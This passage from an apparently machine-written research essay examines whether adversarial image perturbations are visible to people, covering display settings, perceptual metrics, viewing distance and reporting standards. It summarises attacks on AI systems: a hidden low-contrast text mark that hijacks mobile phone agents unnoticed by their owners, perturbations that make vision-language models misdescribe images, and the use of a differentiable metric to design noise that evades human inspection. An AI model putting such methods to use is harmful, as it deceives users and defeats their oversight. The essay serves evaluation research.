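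| ImageNet width in screen pixels | 224 | 224 | 672 |
| CIFAR-10 image pixels per degree | 4.7 | 7 | 4 |
| ImageNet image pixels per degree | 38 | 56 | 32 |

1. Save the attacked images as 8-bit files and load them again, so that the comparison includes any loss from rounding. Check that each one still fools the classifier.
2. Enlarge the clean and attacked copies to the widths in the table, using nearest-neighbour interpolation as the page does. Without this step, the program would assess a thumbnail.
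3. Enter the screen's values into ColorVideoVDP. The number of pixels per degree must be the one for screen pixels, because the enlargement has already accounted for the image pixels.
4. Compare the clean copy with itself, which should score 10, and then with the attacked copy. Leave out the page around the picture, because identical margins would dilute the difference and raise the score.
5. Repeat at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 16 code values. Seeing where the score starts to fall on each screen tells the reader more than a single score at 8/255.
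6. Convert the enlarged images to light with the same display values and run HDR-VDP-3's "side-by-side" setting. Its map shows whether the noise is likely to be noticed in a particular part of the picture, such as the sky.
7. Report the program's version and every value in the table along with the results.

A rough calculation can catch mistakes in the inputs. Based on Ashraf and colleagues' line, the finest stripes at 8/255 in the ImageNet picture have about 3.5 times the threshold contrast on the phone, 2.6 times on the monitor and 1.1 times on the laptop. They should be most visible on the phone, even though it has the sharpest screen, because the browser triples the width of each image pixel. The CIFAR-10 picture's finest stripes should be easy to see on all three screens, because they are between 2 and 3.5 cycles per degree, close to the eye's peak sensitivity. If the program predicts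 that fine noise in the ImageNet picture is most visible on the laptop, the most likely cause is a wrong distance or image size.

A finding about these two photographs can't be extended to the datasets they come from, because some pictures hide noise better than others. A useful estimate needs to cover many images and include results for the least favourable ones as well as the average.

### How far do the predictions extend to adversarial noise?

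Mantiuk and colleagues calibrated ColorVideoVDP on two datasets, neither of which contains adversarial images. UPIQ has 4,159 images with 34 types of distortion. The researchers collected XR-DAVID themselves by showing 77 people videos with eight types of fault that headset displays produce, such as blur, colour fringes and uneven brightness.

One display fault simulated in XR-DAVID resembles pixel-level adversarial noise. To imitate displays with uneven pixel brightness, the researchers changed each pixel's light by a random percentage, separately for each colour channel. Two standard deviations of this change were 12%, 16% or 18%, depending on the severity. An attack at 8/255 changes a mid-grey pixel's light by about 14%, so the sizes are comparable. But the attack also changes black pixels, which a percentage change leaves black, and its pattern is not random. Viewers also saw the videos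 at 77 pixels per degree, about twice as many as on the office monitor.

The developers argue that models built on measurements of human vision extend more easily to conditions outside their calibration data, such as a new screen size, resolution or brightness. As some evidence for this, ColorVideoVDP had a clearly lower prediction error than VMAF, the next best measure, in tests that included three datasets the developers had not used for calibration. Removing the contrast sensitivity function or the masking step made its predictions much worse. The television experiment also supports the argument, since the measures with built-in display models predicted the effect of distance fairly well without being adjusted to that data.

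That argument holds better for new screens than for new kinds of distortion. When Mantiuk and colleagues recalibrated the program with a dataset of compressed videos in place of XR-DAVID, its predictions got worse, and they concluded that the variety of faults in XR-DAVID was essential. The program might also need examples of adversarial noise. Some of the data came from crowdsourced experiments in which people used their own screens, and the researchers had to approximate the viewing conditions for part of UPIQ, so the calibration relies partly on guesses about displays.

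Another limitation is that a quality score describes the whole picture. If noise over an entire plain image lowers the score from 10 to 9, the same noise over only a tenth of the image would lower it by about a third of a point, because of the averaging in step 6. Someone asked to find the noise would look at that part of the image and see it just as well as before. HDR-VDP-3's maps are better suited to this task, although they were not calibrated on adversarial images either.

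The predictions also describe an average observer. Ashraf and colleagues found that people's resolution limits vary widely, so someone with sharper sight may see noise that the average person misses. ColorVideoVDP does not model what attracts attention and assumes that the viewer looks directly at every part of the picture, so it may overestimate what people notice at a glance.

An attacker could also use the program to design the noise. ColorVideoVDP is differentiable, so software can calculate how a small change to any pixel would affect the score. Mantiuk and colleagues used this to remove colour detail from an image where the model predicted that nobody would notice, which made the PNG file 10% smaller. An attacker could search in the same way for changes that fool a classifier but barely lower the score on a chosen screen. The search would tend to find changes whose visibility the model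 underestimates, so a high score from the same program would be weak evidence that people cannot see them.

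## Does a robustness result need a visibility claim, and what must such a claim state?

Many robustness results don't need a visibility claim. If a team reports that a classifier keeps 70% of its accuracy under attack at 8/255, anyone with the software can check the figure without looking at a picture. If the same paper adds that people cannot see the attack, that claim is harder to check because it depends on who is looking and on what screen. Researchers disagree about how much the visibility claim matters.

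### The budget as a rule for a test

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask every defence paper to state what the attacker wants, knows and may do, because otherwise no experiment could contradict its claims. An L∞ limit is exact enough to meet this requirement. Carlini and colleagues admit that it matches real threats poorly, but argue that a classifier that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. Croce and colleagues likewise call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient.

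*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, and rejects the further requirement that it be imperceptible. That requirement would make adversarial examples for humans impossible, because changing a person's answer means changing what they perceive.

This is a sound defence of the accuracy figure, but the figure still rests on the assumption that people would recognise the same object in the perturbed image. Croce and colleagues rely on budgets that earlier researchers chose to keep each image's true label the same. By Bartoldson and colleagues' count, this assumption fails for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set. Researchers can check it by asking people to name the object, without measuring whether anyone notices noise.

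Croce and colleagues also remark in passing that ordinary image corruptions, unlike norm-bounded perturbations, are not imperceptible. Their leaderboard doesn't depend on this remark, and a perturbation of 8/255 is probably visible on an enlarged CIFAR-10 image.

Other researchers use the norm as a substitute for human sight. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines an adversarial example as visually indistinguishable from a natural one, but adopts an L∞ limit because indistinguishability is hard to define rigorously. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) gives much the same reason. In the essay *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain that without some limit, an attacker could replace a cat with a dog, which would change the classifier's answer, but not in an interesting way.

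Using a distance budget in place of invisibility makes experiments possible, but accuracy at 8/255 is not accuracy against all changes that people cannot see. Small shifts of a picture can exceed that budget without looking different. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that raising the budget ε doesn't help, because pictures at the same distance from an original can look very different.

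### Who might be looking?

The argument for requiring invisibility is that a person may inspect the image. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that human perception should limit how much an image may be changed, since anyone can fool a classifier by swapping in a completely different picture.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no compelling case. A less noticeable attack may be easier to deny, or may work for longer before someone detects it, but an attacker who can't hide the change completely can often go ahead anyway. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the video to evade automatic detection, and their audience will put up with it. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it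 over. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) similarly argues that errors caused by visible changes matter just as much and may be more common.

Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker must achieve. Each kind needs a different claim about viewers, which the last column adds.

| The altered input must | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | What to show about viewers |
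|---|---|---|
| be indistinguishable from a given original | none found | they cannot tell the two apart on the stated display |
| keep the original's content | illegal boxing stream | they still recognise the content |
| look unsuspicious | disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and guards | they notice nothing odd, without an original to compare |
| carry some content | spam email | they can read the message |
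| meet no condition | unlocking a stolen phone | nothing |

*When Agents See Differently* (2026) describes an attack on mobile agents, AI programs that operate phone apps, that fits the "unsuspicious" row. The attack puts a low-contrast mark containing text at the top of the phone's screen. The researchers showed screenshots to 186 people. On first viewing, 88.7% reported nothing abnormal, and the others mentioned things like a missing back button. None of the 186 noticed the mark. Visibility matters here because a phone's owner who noticed the mark could stop the agent.

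Leaving out the display causes problems for later researchers too. The developers of the similarity measure SSIM validated it on LIVE Release 2, a set of 779 distorted photographs with human ratings. The viewing conditions for the ratings stayed constant but were never published. *MB-SSIM*, a 2026 paper on a version of SSIM that takes viewing distance into account, therefore had to estimate the pixels per degree.

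### Laboratories and ordinary screens

Few people's homes resemble a laboratory with grey walls and a fixed chair. Li, Joo and colleagues (2020) note in *Controlling for Participants’ Viewing Distance in Large-Scale, Psychophysical Online Experiments* that laboratory studies of vision generally use small samples, whose results may not hold for the wider population. Volunteers on their site, LabintheWild, use many different browsers, devices, lighting and seating, so a detection rate from such a sample may describe the public better than ratings from 18 people in a controlled room.

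However, that rate averages very different views of the same file. Li and colleagues estimated the viewing distances of 793 online participants, which ranged from 17.4 to 68.3 cm, with a mean of 47.3 cm. If all of them had used the 24-inch office monitor, the weakest visible one-pixel stripes around mid-grey would, by Ashraf and colleagues' line, be about ±1 code value for the nearest viewer, ±2 at the mean distance and ±4 for the furthest. A sample with more phones or high-density laptop screens would give a different rate. The average also hides the people who see best, who matter most if a single complaint is enough to expose an attack.

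Studies that don't control viewing conditions are better at disproving invisibility than at proving it. If most participants spot the noise on their own screens, the claim that people can't see it is false, whatever those screens were. But if most participants miss it, someone with a larger or nearer screen may still see it.

### Which claims hold on every screen?

If rounding to 8 bits removes a change entirely, no screen can show it to viewers who receive the 8-bit file. This is the safest claim of invisibility, and it needs no description of the display.

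Some visibility rankings also hold across screens. If the same noise pattern is added at 4/255 and at 8/255, the weaker copy changes each pixel's light by less on any screen whose light rises with code value, and ordinary interpolation weakens both copies in the same proportion. Apart from rounding, the weaker copy should therefore never be easier to see.

Rankings of different patterns are less reliable, because they can reverse with viewing distance. By Deng and Karam's formula, a coarse and a fine pattern can be equally visible at 60 cm, while the coarse one is easier to see at 120 cm and the fine one at 30 cm. Researchers who claim that one attack is less visible than another should therefore check the nearest and furthest plausible viewing distances, and several in between. An L∞ norm can't reveal such a reversal, because it gives the same ranking at every distance.

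Human data for this kind of check exist for ordinary distortions. *MB-SSIM* uses CID:IQ, a set of 690 distorted pictures that 17 observers rated from both 50 and 100 cm (about 32 and 63 pixels per degree). CID:IQ is apparently the only public still-image set with ratings of the same pictures at two distances.

Even on one screen, no single ε marks the point where perturbations become visible. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) estimated from example pictures that gradient-sign noise becomes visible at an L∞ norm of about 15, and that L-BFGS, an attack that spreads its changes less evenly, becomes visible at 100. Neither figure is a general threshold, since workers in Sen and colleagues' study, who saw other pictures on other screens, noticed gradient-sign noise at 4 code values.

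Comparing budgets across datasets also fails when the images appear at different sizes, as with the enlarged CIFAR-10 picture and the ImageNet crop.

### Can there be a worst-case viewer?

Security researchers like to assume the strongest opponent, so one could ask whether an attack would be invisible even to the most determined viewer. Suppose a perturbation contains patterns of several sizes. Pattern k has contrast C_k and repeats every p_k image pixels. A viewer who sees ppd image pixels per degree receives it at f_k = ppd / p_k cycles per degree. The perturbation stays hidden if

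C_k · S(f_k, L) < 1

for every pattern k and every permitted ppd and luminance L, where S is the eye's contrast sensitivity. This treats the patterns separately and ignores texture in the photograph, which can hide more.

Zooming lets the viewer choose ppd and so bring any pattern close to the peak of S. In the office, stripes of ±1 code value around mid-grey have a contrast of about 1.6%, and a viewer needs roughly 0.9% to see stripes at 2.4 cycles per degree. A viewer with unlimited zoom could therefore probably see, on a plain grey area, regular stripes of the smallest amplitude that an 8-bit file can store.

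Raising a monitor's brightness makes perturbations easier to see mainly in dark areas of the image. If the office monitor's white rises from 200 to 400 cd/m², a step of eight code values from 16 increases the luminance by 39% instead of 28%. The same step from 128 increases it by 13.7% instead of 13.5%.

Someone who has the original file can subtract it from the attacked copy and multiply the difference by 100. This makes even a change of one code value obvious, so no perturbation is invisible to that viewer.

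A useful worst case therefore needs limits on the viewer's tools, time and knowledge. For a content moderator, these might be a web browser with fivefold zoom, ten seconds per image and no access to the original image. Knowledge can matter more than magnification. In the phone experiment in *When Agents See Differently*, nobody noticed the mark unprompted. Once the researchers said where to look, 37.1% couldn't see it and about 21.5% saw it only after brightening the picture or zooming in. The remaining 41% or so presumably saw it without doing either. At sixfold magnification, 35.5% still reported seeing nothing. Nine other people used the app on their own phones, and only two could faintly make out the text after being told where it was.

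### How attacks on vision-language models justify their budgets

Attackers can make vision-language models, which answer questions about images, describe things that aren't there. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, report that most attacks prepared on a substitute model use budgets of 8/255 to 16/255. Their own attack, which has full access to the target model, works at smaller budgets. At 4/255, it made a model replace the main object with another (a dog with a cat, for example) in 38.2% of image pairs.

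Zhang and colleagues call such perturbations imperceptible and leave the attacked pictures out of their main example, noting that a change of 4/255 is at most 1.6% of the intensity range. That percentage refers to the range of stored pixel values. At mid-grey, the same change alters the light from the screen by about 7%, and whether anyone sees it depends on the display. Their result is about how small a budget the attack needs, so it doesn't require the claim that the perturbations are imperceptible.

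Their video attack reached 35.9% at 1/255, but visibility thresholds for still pictures don't apply directly to it. The attack alters only the frames that the model samples, about two per second, so in a video with 30 frames per second, the noise would come and go in single frames.

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) calls an attacked photograph of a military tank visually indistinguishable from the original at ε = 0.05, which is about 13 code values if the inputs run from 0 to 1. The evidence is a picture, and a judgement made from a figure can't support a general claim.

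In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants saw 25 attacked and 25 clean images and labelled each one. They flagged 42% of the attacked images at a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. As in the bird survey, these rates mean little without the false alarm rate, and participants labelled clean images less accurately at the smaller budget.

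In a second experiment, ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The researchers told them that half the images were perturbed, though all were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. Participants picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of the two least noticeable attacks. Because everyone had to pick exactly half, these percentages compare the attacks but don't measure how often people detect a perturbation. They still show that attacks with the same L∞ budget can differ greatly in visibility. The description of the experiments doesn't mention the screen, image size or viewing distance.

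*VIP* (2025) uses attacks to hide private parts of images from these models, mostly without a fixed budget. Its unconstrained attacks scored better on image quality than those limited to 0.2, or 51 code values. *VIP* attributes this to texture, since a uniform limit can leave obvious noise in flat regions.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* is more careful and makes "no claim of invisibility". It uses 8/255 because that is the standard budget, and also reports results at 2/255, 4/255 and 16/255. It acknowledges that close inspection reveals the change on some images. It also compares the perturbations with cropping two pixels and resizing, which gave a similar average LPIPS distance (0.074, against 0.067 for the attack). That comparison doesn't settle visibility either, because a slight crop moves edges but leaves a clear sky clear, while an attack can fill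 the sky with noise.

### What BT.500 asks for

Television engineers have worked on these problems since 1974, when the first version of BT.500 appeared. The current version, ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), describes two viewing environments. In the laboratory environment, the room is dim, the screen's peak luminance is between 70 and 250 cd/m², and the wall behind it has about 15% of that luminance. In the home environment, 200 lux falls on the screen, and its peak luminance is up to 500 cd/m². ITU considers these conditions slightly more demanding than typical home viewing.

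A visibility experiment needs at least 15 observers unless the test method specifies a different number, and researchers should call a smaller one "informal". Observers take eyesight and colour-vision tests, see training examples, and work for no more than half an hour at a time. Researchers switch off the screen's image processing and set its brightness with the backlight, because scaling the signal loses precision. They should also include difficult pictures, because results from easy pictures do not extrapolate to difficult ones. For adversarial noise, the difficult pictures are those with clear skies or plain walls.

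BT.500's viewing distance suits adversarial images less well. One of its two options, the design viewing distance, puts the viewer where one pixel spans one minute of arc, or 60 pixels per degree. For a picture with 480 rows, this is about seven picture heights. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* used the same multiple for photographs with 299 rows, which would have needed 11.5 heights. A CIFAR-10 image would need 107 heights, or 7.6 metres if it were enlarged eightfold on the office monitor.

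One-pixel stripes at 8/255 become invisible at just under 60 pixels per degree, so a study that followed this rule exactly could miss noise that someone at a desk would see.

The ITU asks researchers to report the test material, the reference, the observers' characteristics, and the screen's size, make and model. It also warns against treating most scores as absolute, because they depend on the range of pictures in the test.

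### Measuring a stranger's screen

Online studies can't send everyone the same monitor, but they can estimate the viewing distance. Li and colleagues' "virtual chinrest" does it in two steps:

1. The participant holds a bank card against the screen and adjusts a picture of a card until the two match. Cards are 85.60 mm wide, so the width of the picture in pixels gives the number of pixels per millimetre.
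2. The participant closes the right eye and stares at a black square while a red dot moves to the left. The dot vanishes when it enters the blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the participant presses a key. If the dot is then s millimetres from the square, the viewing distance is d = s / tan 13.5°.

On the office monitor, the picture of the card would be 309 pixels wide. If the dot vanished 520 pixels from the square, the distance s between them would be 144 mm and the viewing distance d would be about 60 cm.

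Li and colleagues tested the method on 19 people with their heads in a physical chinrest 53 cm from the screen, and the average error was 2.36 cm. The average error was 3.25 cm for 12 people sitting freely at three distances from a 13-inch and a 23-inch screen. On the office monitor, an error of that size at 53 cm would change the predicted contrast threshold for one-pixel stripes by about 11%, far less than the fivefold range between the nearest and furthest online viewers.

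Individual errors can be larger. The measured angle of the blind spot's edge ranged from 11.5 to 16.0 degrees, so assuming 13.5 could underestimate one person's distance by 15% and overestimate another's by 20%. People also move, and a participant's estimated distance typically varied by 3.9 cm within one online session, which is a reason to repeat the dot test. *The functional role of spatial anisotropies in ensemble perception*, a study by other researchers of how people judge groups of objects, used the procedure for two online experiments alongside two in a laboratory.

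The card test measures CSS pixels, so the study's web page must also record how many screen pixels each one covers. Otherwise the researchers won't know whether the browser smoothed the noise.

A gamma match can measure the screen's transfer function, which the virtual chinrest doesn't. The page shows alternating black and white rows beside a plain grey patch. The participant steps back until the rows blend, then adjusts the patch until the two look equally bright. The rows' average light is halfway between the screen's black and white, so the matching code value is the V at which E(V) = 0.5. Panel leakage and reflected room light add equally to both sides, so they don't affect the match.

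A screen with an exponent of 2.0 would match at code value 180, and one with an exponent of 2.4 would match at 191. The sRGB curve matches at 188 and a plain 2.2 curve at 186, and most people can't tell those two values apart. The method also requires one image row per screen row, since any resizing blends the rows before they reach the screen.

Neither test measures screen brightness or room light, so an online study should be most cautious about noise in dark regions, where both matter most.

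### What to report

A full description need not be long. *Foveated Diffusion* (2026), which tests a way of generating images with less detail away from the point of gaze, gives the monitor's model and resolution, a peak luminance of 250 cd/m², a distance of 63.5 cm fixed by a headrest, and the resulting 24 pixels per degree. A paper that claims people can't see an adversarial perturbation should give the following:

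| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Image pixels per degree | 38 (ImageNet crop, pixel for pixel, 24-inch 1920 × 1080 monitor at 60 cm) |
| Interpolation | none, or nearest-neighbour at 8 times |
| Transfer function | sRGB, measured |
| Brightness | white 200 cd/m², black 0.2 cd/m² |
| Room light | 500 lux, screen reflectivity 1% |
| Bit depth | 8-bit PNG on an 8-bit panel |
| Task | one image at a time, no time limit, "has anyone altered this picture?" |
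| Reference image | not shown; clean images mixed in at random |

Researchers should report the false alarm rate and the number of viewers with the result. If they can't supply a measured value, they can give a range, such as 30 to 60 image pixels per degree, and test the claim at both ends. A paper that uses 8/255 only to compare its results with earlier ones can leave out the table, as long as it doesn't call the perturbations "imperceptible".
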